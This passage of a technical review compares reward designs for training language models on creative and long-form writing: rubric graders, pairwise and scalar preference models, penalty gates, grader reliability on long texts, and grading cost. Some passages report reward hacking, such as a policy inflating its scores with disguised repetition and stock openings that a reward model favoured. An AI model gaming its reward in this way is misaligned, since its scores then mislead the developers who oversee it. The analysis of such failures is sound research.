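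The reward can also be distorted when the grader fails to return a valid mark for a single criterion, because that criterion is then left out of both the points earned and the points possible. A draft with marks of 8, 8 and 2, each out of 10, gets a reward of 0.6. If the grader returns the 2 in an unusable form, the same draft gets 0.8.

### Where Writer-R1's improvement came from

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B wrote five responses to each of 15,000 requests, and the policy learned to imitate whichever response scored highest on the rubric. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, used the remaining 4,000 or so requests. The table shows Qwen3-4B's WritingBench score after each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the benchmark's own critic as the judge.

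| Training of Qwen3-4B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (Writer-R1-4B) | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain of 0.182. Writing the rubrics in three steps instead of one made twice as much difference, but not only through reinforcement learning. The better rubrics also improved the examples the model imitated and the guidance in its prompt at test time.

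The guidance alone may explain much of the gain. The table doesn't include an untrained Qwen3-4B with a rubric in its prompt, but a separate experiment gives some idea of how much criteria can help without training. Zhao and colleagues had other models revise their own drafts up to four times using criteria from RubricGen-4B. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 with these revisions, almost the same score as the trained Writer-R1-4B.

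WritingBench's critic also resembles the training reward, since RubricGen-4B learned to write criteria much like the benchmark's, including score bands two points wide. This similarity might explain why DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored lower, at 0.838, when it revised its drafts using human-curated rubrics. On RubricBench, by contrast, human rubrics led to far more accurate judgments than machine-written ones.

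Other judges confirmed that the models had improved. On HelloBench, a benchmark of long answers and texts, the smaller model's score from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rose from 0.641 to 0.700, and the larger model's rose from 0.682 to 0.733. Four human experts marked anonymised responses to WritingBench queries, and their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. These gains are nearly as large as those the critic measured. But the experts used the benchmark's criteria and scale, so their scores measure how well the responses met those criteria. We don't know how often the experts would have preferred the trained model's text in a direct comparison.

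For literature and art, the ranking of Writer-R1-4B and LongWriter-Zero depends on the judge. LongWriter-Zero, which has 32 billion parameters, is the only outside system with a comparable purpose and a learned writing reward. WritingBench's critic scored Writer-R1-4B higher, at 0.84 to 0.79, and Kimi-K2 scored them about equal, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5.1 scored LongWriter-Zero higher by 0.03 and 0.05. The two systems differ in size, data and training method, so LongWriter-Zero can't serve as a preference-model baseline.

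### One criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 200 story prompts, using the same 13 criteria for all of them rather than a separate rubric for each. A frozen copy of the original model judged the drafts instead of a stronger grader. The researchers argue that a model can often recognise the better of two stories even if it couldn't have written it.

The policy writes eight drafts for a prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion. A draft's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven it beats. Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

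The 100-step interval comes from an experiment that showed reward hacking. When the researchers trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the target before the policy has exploited the old one very far.

To see what each part of the method contributed, the researchers also trained policies without the pairwise comparisons or without the gradual schedule. FictionBench and Creative Writing v3 are story tests, and the figures are win rates against the untrained model. The third test, by Lech Mazur, scores stories that must include ten given elements. GPT-5.2 judged all three.

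| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | Mazur's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 77.0 |
| All criteria, drafts scored separately | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| All criteria, drafts compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added gradually, scored separately | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Criteria added gradually, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Most of the gain came from comparing drafts in pairs. Gradually adding the criteria contributed another 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3, but lowered the score on Mazur's test. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 judges seven times each, so the standard error could be as high as 7 points and the 4.3-point gain could easily be chance.

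The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter on FictionBench, where three random orders had win rates of 74% to 81%, but on Creative Writing v3 their win rates ranged from 51% to 72%. The first random order's results on FictionBench and Mazur's test are identical to the main run's, which may be a copying error.

FictionBench uses GPT-5.2, a different model from the training judge, to compare pairs of stories, but its criteria of originality, coherence, plot and following the prompt all closely resemble criteria used in training. With Claude 4.5 Opus as the judge, the trained model won 59.2% of pairwise comparisons on Creative Writing v3, while its rubric score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

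The professional annotators mentioned earlier provide stronger evidence because they preferred the trained model overall, with a 70.5% win rate. They also favoured it on six narrower questions, from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity, and showed no significant tendency to favour longer stories. However, they compared it only with the untrained Qwen3-4B, so their choices show that the training worked, but not that it worked better than training on ordinary rubric scores or a preference model.

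Some signs suggest that the full method did less damage than separate scoring. On a measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 11.5, the policy trained on separate scores 13.6, and the one trained with the full method 7.5. The policy trained on separate scores also inserted stray symbols and non-English words into some stories.

None of the writing baselines uses rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers tested such rubrics in medicine, where the rubrics raised the HealthBench score by 13.5% and the gradual method with 13 fixed criteria raised it by 14.6%. The medical result is a poor guide to writing, because a judge can check a list of side effects much more reliably than it can check a plot.

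### Learning from screenwriters

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li and colleagues used a much larger policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. Its task is to write the next part of a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what happens next. They trained it first on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then with the pairwise generative reward model described earlier.

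To build that reward model, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge more than 4,000 pairs that screenwriters had already judged. Its verdicts matched theirs in both presentation orders on only about 1,400 pairs, compared with the roughly 1,000 expected from flipping a coin for each order. They first trained the reward model to imitate Gemini's reasoning on those 1,400 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on the remaining screenwriter-judged pairs and on pairs where several language models gave the same verdict in both orders.

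This account comes from the paper's main text, but an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations. If the appendix is right, the reward model learned mostly to predict language models' preferences. Its measured agreement with screenwriters would still be the same.

People compared the resulting stories with those of three rivals on 300 new prompts:

| Rival | Preferred the trained policy | Tie | Preferred the rival |
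|---|---|---|---|
| The policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The policy trained on a scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These judgments are less directly related to the training reward than the expert scores in *Writer-R1*, because people chose between whole stories. The comparison with the scalar reward model also varies the training method, not just the reward. The matched comparison described earlier kept the training method the same, but its scalar model still predicted screenwriters' choices poorly.

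The experiment has no rubric baseline, so it can't show whether training on the screenwriters' preferences works better than training on a good checklist. A baseline would have been easy to add because the outline and character profiles already contain requirements that a grader could check, such as an argument taking place or a shy character staying shy.

### What do two graders have to agree on?

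An expert such as a screenwriter can't score every draft in a training run, but a cheaper grader might learn enough of the expert's standard to do it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (May 2026) describes distilling an expert's scores into a rubric that a weaker grader can follow. The weaker grader only has to agree with the expert about which drafts are better than the average of their group, even if its scores differ from the expert's.

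For example, suppose an expert and a weaker grader both score four drafts out of 10:

| Draft | Expert's score | Advantage | Weaker grader's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.26 | 7 | −1.26 |
| B | 5 | −0.63 | 7.5 | −0.63 |
| C | 7 | +0.63 | 8.5 | +0.63 |
| D | 8 | +1.26 | 9 | +1.26 |

The expert and the weaker grader score every draft differently. The expert rates draft A poor, while the weaker grader rates it quite good. But the weaker grader's score is always half the expert's plus 5, and GRPO removes both the shift and the change of scale, so the policy gets the same update from either grader.

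Two graders can agree on which drafts are above average without agreeing on their order. If the weaker grader gave C a 9 and D an 8.5, it would rank the best two drafts in the wrong order. Training would still reinforce both and discourage A and B, but it would reinforce C more strongly than D. Over thousands of prompts, this kind of mistake would train the policy to imitate whatever raised C's score with the weaker grader.

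A bias matters only if it affects some drafts more than others. If the grader gives an extra point only to drafts with an elaborate first paragraph, that point can lift one of them from below the average to above it. A developer therefore has to check agreement on the policy's current drafts and recheck it as the drafts change.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* includes a calculation that makes a similar point about comparisons. Take two drafts from the same policy and let the judge choose one. On average, compared with picking at random, this improves quality by

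gain = average difference in quality × (weighted accuracy − ½)

Weighted accuracy is how often the judge picks the better draft, with each pair weighted by its difference in quality. If the drafts in a pair differ by 0.2 on average and the weighted accuracy is 75%, the gain is 0.05. The researchers prove that, for a small, idealised update that rewards each draft according to its win rate, the policy's average quality rises in proportion to this gain.

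Even with a good judge, training can stall if the policy's drafts become too similar. Training can also make the writing worse if the judge begins to favour the worse of two drafts when they differ greatly in quality. Held-out accuracy may not reveal this second problem because it gives equal weight to pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart.

### Adding the two scores together

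A developer who has both a preference model and a rubric grader can combine them in several ways. The simplest is a weighted sum:

reward = λ × preference score + (1 − λ) × rubric score

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the intended balance between the two scores. The actual balance also depends on how much each score varies within a group, because the one that varies more has more influence, as with the criteria in a rubric. If the preference scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the rubric scores have one of 0.05, a λ of 0.5 gives the preference model 16 times as much influence as the rubric. The developer can standardise both scores within the group first, but when every draft meets the rubric about equally well, this magnifies small random differences in the rubric scores.

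None of these projects adds a human-preference score to a per-prompt rubric score. The closest evidence is a side experiment in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which added a bonus for drafts that differed from the rest of their group. The researchers standardised the bonus and multiplied it by 0.1, giving it a standard deviation of 0.1. When eight drafts compete in pairs, the standard deviation of their win rates can't exceed about 0.33, so the bonus varied at least 30% as much as the main reward. With the bonus, the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 60.0%, while the score on Mazur's test rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

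A weighted sum also lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on the other. That may suit a poem, but a price notice that gives the wrong price shouldn't score well because its tone is charming.

### Making some requirements compulsory

The alternative is a gate, which gives a draft its preference score if it meets certain requirements and a fixed low reward if it doesn't. A developer might want a gate because training on human preferences can improve a model's writing but make it worse at following instructions, as happened in the *RLMR* experiment described earlier.

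*UniCreative* uses a penalty that is close to a gate. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning them on example texts. Their preference-trained judge, described earlier, compares each draft with a randomly chosen one from the same group, without seeing any plan. The winner gets +2 and the loser −2. The policy is supposed to write a plan before a long piece and to start a short one directly, and a draft that doesn't follow this rule loses 5 points.

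The table shows four drafts of a short poem, assuming that none has a length penalty:

| Draft | Beats its reference | Includes a plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | No | No | −2 | +0.16 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −3 | −0.16 |
| D | No | Yes | −7 | −1.41 |

This sum works like a gate because breaking the rule subtracts 5 points, while winning instead of losing adds only 4. A draft that breaks the rule therefore always ranks below one that follows it. Here training slightly reinforces B, which lost its comparison, and slightly discourages C, which won. Once all the drafts follow the rule, the comparison alone determines the reward.

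With the 5-point penalty, the policy can still learn when all four drafts include a plan, because the better poems get higher rewards than the worse ones. A strict gate would give all four the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

Wei and colleagues penalize length errors more gently. The penalty grows as a short piece runs further over its limit or a long piece falls further below its minimum, up to 5 points. A winning draft with a length error still beats a losing draft with none unless the penalty exceeds 4 points.

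The paper reports that this training improved both long and short writing. Finding out how much of the improvement came from the gate would require repeating the run with the same judge and a smaller penalty.

A gate works best for requirements that a script can check, such as a word limit or the presence of a plan. If a language model decides whether a draft passes, one wrong decision can take away all of a good draft's reward. The fallback reward in *Writer-R1* can accidentally have the same effect, since a failed scoring call puts a good draft at the bottom of its group.

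### Letting readers' choices set the weights

Preferences can also decide which criteria belong in the reward and how much each one counts. The developer has a grader mark both texts in each preference pair, then finds the weights that best predict which text people chose. The Bradley–Terry model works for this if a weighted sum of marks replaces the single score:

probability that people prefer A to B = sigmoid(w₁ × difference on criterion 1 + w₂ × difference on criterion 2 + …)

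In the lighthouse example from the beginning, story A scored 1 point higher than story B for premise, 6 lower for keeping to the second person, 3 higher for its plot turn, 1 higher for imagery and 3 higher for its ending. If every criterion has a weight of 0.1, the weighted sum of these differences is 0.2 and the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 55%. If weights learned from a set of readers' choices were instead 0.05 for the second person, 0.2 for the ending and 0.1 for the others, the sum would be 0.8 and the chance 69%, as the scalar reward model predicted.

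The developer now has both a probability and a readable list of reasons. A weight near zero suggests that readers don't care about a criterion, and a negative weight suggests that they dislike what it rewards. But these weights describe what readers enjoy, so if the instructions explicitly asked for the second person, the developer may want to keep it compulsory even though readers forgave the slip.

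The developer can estimate a criterion's weight from preferences only if the criterion recurs. A rubric for one product launch may require the launch date, and no collection of preferences will contain enough other pairs with that criterion. The developer could instead estimate one weight for a whole class of criteria, such as required facts, or train a model to choose criteria that lead to the right verdict, as Rubric-ARM does. But Rubric-ARM's accuracy on creative writing doesn't show how well a policy trained on it would write.

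The 13 fixed criteria in *Rubric Curriculum RL* would be a good place to try learned weights, because every story is scored on all of them. The weights currently follow a set schedule. In the last 100 steps, the criterion for originality and unresolved mystery makes up half of the reward, while each of the other twelve, which include plot and character, makes up about 4%. The researchers suggest discovering criteria from preference data as future work, and the same data could show whether readers care that much about originality.

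## Do the graders stay reliable on long texts?

Nobody has properly tested with human readers whether graders stay reliable on long texts. In the main writing tests, people mostly judged texts of under about 2,000 words, and the labels in the main benchmark of longer compositions come from language models. When researchers hid errors in texts of up to 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 English words), a scalar reward model handled the extra length better than GPT-4o. But hidden errors are simpler than the faults that usually spoil long writing, such as slack pacing or plot contradictions.

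### How long were the texts that people judged?

The stories in LitBench average 550 words, and Fein and colleagues removed any over 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The edited paragraphs used for WQRM are at most 400 words long. The preferred English texts in WritingPreferenceBench have a median length of about 962 words. High accuracy on these tests is therefore evidence only about short pieces. A reader may enjoy a narrator's voice for two pages and be sick of it after forty, which votes on 550-word stories can't show.

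WritingBench lets models write up to 16,000 tokens, but few do. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues found that most models stopped at around 3,000 tokens and that smaller ones began to repeat themselves beyond that. Only Qwen-Max and LongWriter, a model built for long output, handled longer responses well. The pairs for the human comparison came from randomly chosen models, so probably very few contained two long texts. The agreement rates of 79% to 87% also cover all lengths, so a grader could have done badly on the longest responses without lowering the rates much.

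### Does WritingBench's critic read to the end?

The two versions of the WritingBench paper describe the critic's 2,048-token limit differently. In the first, the critic's input is "capped at 2,048 tokens for scoring stability". In the published version, Wu and colleagues write that a maximum length of 2,048 tokens ensures "efficient and reliable output generation", which sounds like a limit on what the critic writes.

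The second reading is more plausible. The critic's input includes the writing request as well as the response, and 171 of the 1,239 requests in the first version exceed 3,000 tokens. A cap on the whole input would leave no room for a response to those requests. The project's README also lists a "max_length" of 2,048 for scoring beside one of 16,000 for generating responses, and the 16,000 is a limit on output. However, neither point rules out a separate cap on the response, so anyone using the critic as a reward should check the scoring code. A quick test is to replace the second half of a long story with unrelated text and see whether the marks change.

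If a grader did stop at 2,048 tokens, it would read only the first quarter of an 8,000-token story. Two drafts with the same opening would get the same marks, apart from random variation, even if one ended well and the other became repetitive. Training would then reinforce a bad ending whenever the opening was good. On a criterion such as "earns its ending", the grader might fail every long story because it would see each one break off. The policy would then learn to finish within 2,048 tokens.

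### What length does to each design

Even a grader that reads everything has a harder job on a long text, for reasons that depend on its design.

A scalar reward model gives a text of any length a single score. If a novella has eleven good chapters and one terrible one, that score has to reflect how much the terrible chapter matters, along with the prose, the plot and everything else. If the model was trained on 550-word stories, its training data included no preferences that depended on a single weak chapter.

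A pairwise reward model has to process two texts in a single input. Two 10,000-word stories take up about 27,000 tokens, not counting instructions, and the passages the model has to compare may be 13,000 tokens apart. It could easily end up comparing whichever parts it retains best.

A rubric grader can look for evidence on each criterion separately, which suits criteria that one passage can satisfy. To check whether a report states its budget, the grader only has to find the budget. But such criteria get easier to meet as a text gets longer. A 10,000-word story can pass "uses concrete imagery" with one vivid paragraph, even if the rest is flat.

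Other faults only appear when passages are compared. Imagine a twelve-chapter story in which Ana's brother dies in chapter 2 and telephones her in chapter 9. Both chapters may be excellent, and a grader that marks them separately will pass both. Finding the contradiction means comparing the two, and twelve chapters make 66 possible pairs. Repetition and pacing also have to be judged across chapters, since a third quarrel in a kitchen is only a fault because of the first two. A criterion like "has no contradictions" specifies what to look for, but doesn't improve the grader's ability to use details from chapter 2 when it reads chapter 9.

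### A benchmark of long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models and language-model judges on long responses. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The writing part has about 330 items, in which preferred responses average 2,779 tokens and rejected ones 2,090. The longest rejected response has more than 32,000 tokens.

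Outside mathematics, each item has one preferred response and three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. Scalar models score the four separately. The researchers tested the language models in two ways, once choosing among all four responses and once scoring each response alone. These are some of the results on writing:

| Grader | Chooses among four | Scores each alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B reward model (scalar) | – | 83.1% |
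| Llama 3.1 70B reward model (scalar) | – | 81.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B (scalar) | – | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 40.3% |

The margin of error is about four points, so the scalar models have at most a small lead over the best language models. Their real advantage is that they can usefully score one text at a time. Language models often gave several responses the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted an item as wrong if any rejected response tied with the preferred one. That's harsh, since a tie in training gives no signal rather than a wrong one. Claude Opus 4 seems to be an exception, but its row contains an error, because its overall score for this method (58.9%) is lower than its score on each of the five tasks.

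These figures measure agreement with a rubric grader rather than with readers, because no person chose the preferred responses. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses against them, then Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the preferred response beat the other three. A scalar model that scores 83% is good at predicting GPT-4o's rubric-based verdicts. Without the criteria, GPT-4o itself picked the preferred response only 57% of the time. Either the criteria changed its judgments or its judgments of long texts aren't very stable.

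The items may also be fairly easy, because preferred responses came largely from strong commercial models and rejected ones from smaller models. In the writing part, the preferred responses are also a third longer on average. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is valuable in long writing, but they don't report how often the longest response was the preferred one.

Their table doesn't really support their conclusion that reward models do much worse on long responses than on general ones. Many of the scalar models score around 90% on the original RewardBench, but that test offers two responses, while the long-response test offers four. RewardBench 2 also mostly uses four, and there the Tulu model scores 72.2% and GPT-4.1 scores 72.3%, compared with 73.9% and 74.6% on the long responses.

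### Hiding an error in a long text

To isolate the effect of length, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each answer and inserted a false or harmful statement into one, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in the other. A grader should prefer the copy without the error. The experiment used 7,200 pairs, which is consistent with testing one error at a time at one position per thousand tokens.

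GPT-4o was fairly accurate on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It caught errors near the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle. Other researchers had already found this weakness in language models reading long documents.

The scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was much less sensitive to length, but it was more accurate when the error came late in the text. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because both inputs in its training data start with the same request and differ only afterwards. It may also be because scalar models usually compute their score after the last token, which is furthest from the beginning of the text. Training a policy with such a model could penalize mistakes less when they come early in the text.

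If GPT-4o's weakness depends on position in the whole input, it creates a particular problem for judging long stories in pairs, because the middle of the input contains the first story's ending and the second story's opening. Showing each pair in both orders would help, since each ending would then come last once.

The experiment used only one model of each kind, both from 2024. The test was also narrow, because a grader can catch a false sentence without using the rest of the text. The example of Ana's dead brother would be a better test, because only a reader who remembers the funeral would recognize the phone call as a mistake.

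In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues built 30,000 training pairs with the same automatic labelling, divided them into four groups by length, and trained both scalar and generative reward models on each group. The scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they had trained on, while the generative ones tended to do better after training on longer texts. A scalar model trained on short stories might therefore work on longer ones, but the experiment didn't test this against readers' choices between long stories.

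### Long inputs are a different problem

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, Long-RewardBench. Its inputs reach 128,000 tokens, but most of that length is source material. A typical item contains a long document, a question and two or more answers, and the grader must pick the answer that fits the document best. The tasks include question answering, summarisation, citation and code, but not creative writing. The correct rankings came from automatic measures, such as how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

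Four generative judges did well on inputs of under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, which is unlikely to result from bad judgment alone. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignored the required output format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts, so many of the failures were probably unusable answers.

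Simply stretching the models' input limit to 128,000 tokens improved their results on long inputs but damaged them on short ones. Tang and colleagues instead trained judges in two stages:

1. They found the passages of a document that mattered for the verdict and had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. They then put the other passages back and trained the judge to reach the same verdict from the full document, mixing in ordinary short examples.
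2. Several reward models scored each answer separately and explained their scores. The judge learned to prefer explanations that matched the majority's verdict over ones that didn't.

This raised Qwen3-8B's average from 31.3% to 43.9%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Even so, both models were only slightly better than random guessing, which Tang and colleagues put at 37.5%.

The method could help a grader that reads nineteen finished chapters and judges drafts of the twentieth. If a draft brings Ana's brother back to life, the grader needs to find the passage where he died, and this training should make it better at that. But the first stage assumes that a few passages contain everything the verdict depends on. Pacing can't be judged from a few passages, because a middle section is slow only in relation to the rest of the book.

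### Training a model to write thousands of words

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented attempt to train a policy for very long output. The team, which is not the one behind WritingBench, trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on real chatbot requests that called for long answers, allowing up to 14,000 tokens per draft. They scored each draft with three rewards, for length, writing quality and format.

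For the length reward, a language model called QwQ-32B estimates a suitable word range for each request. A 3,000-word essay has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, and any draft inside it earns 1. Outside the range, the reward is

too short: words ÷ lower limit

too long: (maximum − words) ÷ (maximum − upper limit)

If the maximum is 12,000 words, a draft 20% below the lower limit gets 0.80, while one 20% above the upper limit gets 0.92. Writing too much is penalized less than writing too little, at least for an essay of this length.

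The writing reward is a scalar model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs that people labelled. Wu and colleagues' description of their approach as free of annotated data is therefore true only of the policy's training. They don't report the number of pairs or the length of the texts, so it's unclear whether the model was trained on any comparisons between two long texts.

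The format reward checks that a draft has one planning section followed by one answer, and it penalises repetition, which would otherwise be an easy way to reach the required length.

Wu and colleagues rescale each reward within the group before averaging:

advantage = (length advantage + writing advantage + format advantage) ÷ 3

This has the usual drawbacks of averaging standardised scores. If every draft in a group is slightly too short and the length rewards run from 0.97 to 0.99, that small spread counts as much as a large difference in quality. A repetitive draft with a format advantage of −1.2 still averages +0.2 if it scores +1.0 for length and +0.8 for writing.

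The policy exploited these rewards. Besides the disguised repetition and showy keywords mentioned earlier, it began opening pieces with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which the writing reward model reliably scored highly. Wu and colleagues had also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made such exploits easier to learn. Stronger checks for repetition reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

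Planning before answering and further pretraining both made a large difference, though neither involved the graders. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests that the team compiled, the policy reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 668 when it answered directly and 1,221 when it planned first. Further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, raised the rating to 1,447. On WritingBench's length criteria, the score rose from 7.0 to 7.4 with planning and to 8.5 with both. Wu and colleagues didn't train a version with any one of the three rewards removed, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

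### Did the long writing get better?

The finished LongWriter-Zero model's Arena-Write rating was 104 points above those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 65% of comparisons. But the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which the team had also used as the base for its writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share preferences. On WritingBench, LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 8.68, and its 8.4 for literature and art was below DeepSeek-R1's 8.6.

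On LongBench-Write, which scores length and quality separately, most of LongWriter-Zero's advantage came from length. It scored 84.2 for length, compared with Mistral Large's 65.6, but their quality scores were almost the same, at 88.4 and 88.3. Writing as much as the user asked for is useful, and many models can't do it, but it isn't the same as writing better chapters.

GPT-4.1 also compared LongWriter-Zero with six other models on about 200 real requests, reading each pair of responses in both orders. LongWriter-Zero won 62% to 98% of these comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. The judge's instructions probably helped LongWriter-Zero a little, since they included sufficient length and detail as a criterion and allowed justified repetition.

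Three annotators with undergraduate degrees then compared LongWriter-Zero's responses with those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They rated more pairs equal than GPT-4.1 had, which lowered the win rates slightly, but they still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall. The Decoder's account suggests they also compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, but they didn't, so the evidence for its lead over that model comes only from automatic judges.

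The human result is good evidence that a scalar writing reward, combined with simple checks on length and repetition, can train a model whose answers people like. It doesn't show how well the reward model judged the longest drafts, because Wu and colleagues report only one win rate against each rival model, combining requests for short and long texts. Separate win rates would show whether readers still preferred LongWriter-Zero when answers ran to several thousand words.

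## What does each grader cost as texts get longer?

For drafts of 10,000 tokens, a rubric grader that marks all its criteria in one call processes only about 5% more text than a scalar reward model. Using a separate call for each of ten criteria multiplies the text processed by ten, and comparing every pair of 16 drafts multiplies it by almost 15. Costs don't rise in the same proportion, because providers charge more for output than for input and discount repeated input. On short texts, separate calls for each criterion have cost less than twice as much as a single call.

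### Costs before training starts

A scalar reward model needs preference pairs and a training run before it can grade anything, but the training run is cheap. Fein and colleagues estimate that all their work on LitBench took 500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A40 cards, including failed runs, experiments on filtering and tests of untrained judges. A model with 1 billion parameters trained in about 3 hours, and one with 8 billion took up to a day. Assuming each card rents for $1 per hour, all 500 hours would cost $500.

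Their preference labels were free because Reddit users had already voted. New labels would cost much more than the computing, and their price rises with the length of the text. At 250 words a minute, a reader needs about four and a half minutes for two 550-word stories and an hour for two 7,500-word stories (roughly 10,000 tokens each). If readers earn $20 an hour, a judgment costs about $1.50 for the short pair and $20 for the long one. A thousand long pairs would cost $20,000, even with one reader per pair.

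The cost of writing rubrics depends on the number of prompts and hardly at all on the length of the drafts. A developer can use an expensive model to write the rubrics and a cheaper one to grade. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* for about 100,000 questions based on scientific documents. They used GPT-OSS-120B to write the questions and rubrics, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B to grade the answers. They point out that a developer pays for a rubric once but for grading at every training step.

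### Counting what the grader reads

Suppose the policy writes G drafts of L tokens each for a prompt of P tokens, and the rubric has K criteria of R tokens each. The table gives the grader's input for one prompt when G is 16, P is 500, K is 10 and R is 50.

| Grader | Input tokens | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | G(P + L) | 24,000 | 168,000 |
| Rubric, one call per draft | G(P + L + KR) | 32,000 | 176,000 |
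| Rubric, one call per criterion | GK(P + L + R) | 248,000 | 1,688,000 |
| The same, with prompt caching | G(P + L + KR) + 0.1G(K − 1)(P + L) | 53,600 | 327,200 |
| Pairs, each draft against one reference | (G − 1)(P + 2L) | 37,500 | 307,500 |
| Pairs, every draft against every other | ½G(G − 1)(P + 2L) | 300,000 | 2,460,000 |

With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of the start of a request and charges less when later requests start with the same text. The fourth row assumes that each request puts the prompt and draft first and the criterion last. For each draft, the provider charges full price for the first call and a tenth of that price for the shared text in the other nine. The row therefore gives the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same, although the grader still receives 1,688,000 tokens.

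The rubric makes the grader's input a third longer than the scalar model's for 1,000-token drafts, but only about 5% longer for 10,000-token drafts. The number of times the grader reads each draft matters much more. In a group of 16 drafts, BRPO compares one random draft with the other 15, which takes a little less than two readings per draft on average. Comparing all pairs takes 15 readings per draft, and doubling the group to 32 drafts would roughly quadruple the total. Judging each pair in both orders, or taking several votes, multiplies these figures again.

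The formulas leave out the grader's general instructions, which can be longer than the draft. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, each call for a single criterion began with about 1,640 tokens of instructions. Repeating them in 160 calls would add about 262,000 tokens. That would more than double the 248,000-token total for short drafts but increase the total for long drafts by only about 16%.

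### What a token costs

The computing needed to read a text is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of model parameters. LongWriter-Zero's scalar reward model has 72 billion parameters, so reading 168,000 tokens with it takes about 90% as much computing as reading 1,688,000 tokens over ten separate calls to an 8-billion-parameter judge. A developer would therefore save very little computing by choosing the scalar model over the small judge.

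A rubric grader also writes its verdicts, and often reasons before giving them. At the list prices in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, charges $0.20 per million tokens of input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output. In that study, it produced an average of about 114 tokens per verdict when it marked the whole rubric and 173 when it marked one criterion per call. Applying these figures to the example gives the cost of grading 16 drafts:

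| Rubric grading with Luna | 1,000-token drafts | 10,000-token drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One call per draft | 2.8 cents | 5.7 cents |
| One call per criterion, cached | 4.4 cents | 9.9 cents |
| One call per criterion, uncached | 8.3 cents | 37.1 cents |

Making the drafts ten times longer only doubles the cost of the single call, because output accounts for more than three quarters of its cost on short drafts. Separate uncached calls cost about three times as much as the single call on short drafts and six and a half times as much on the longer ones. These estimates assume that Luna writes no more about a long draft than about a short one. They also leave out the general instructions and the surcharge for storing text in the cache.

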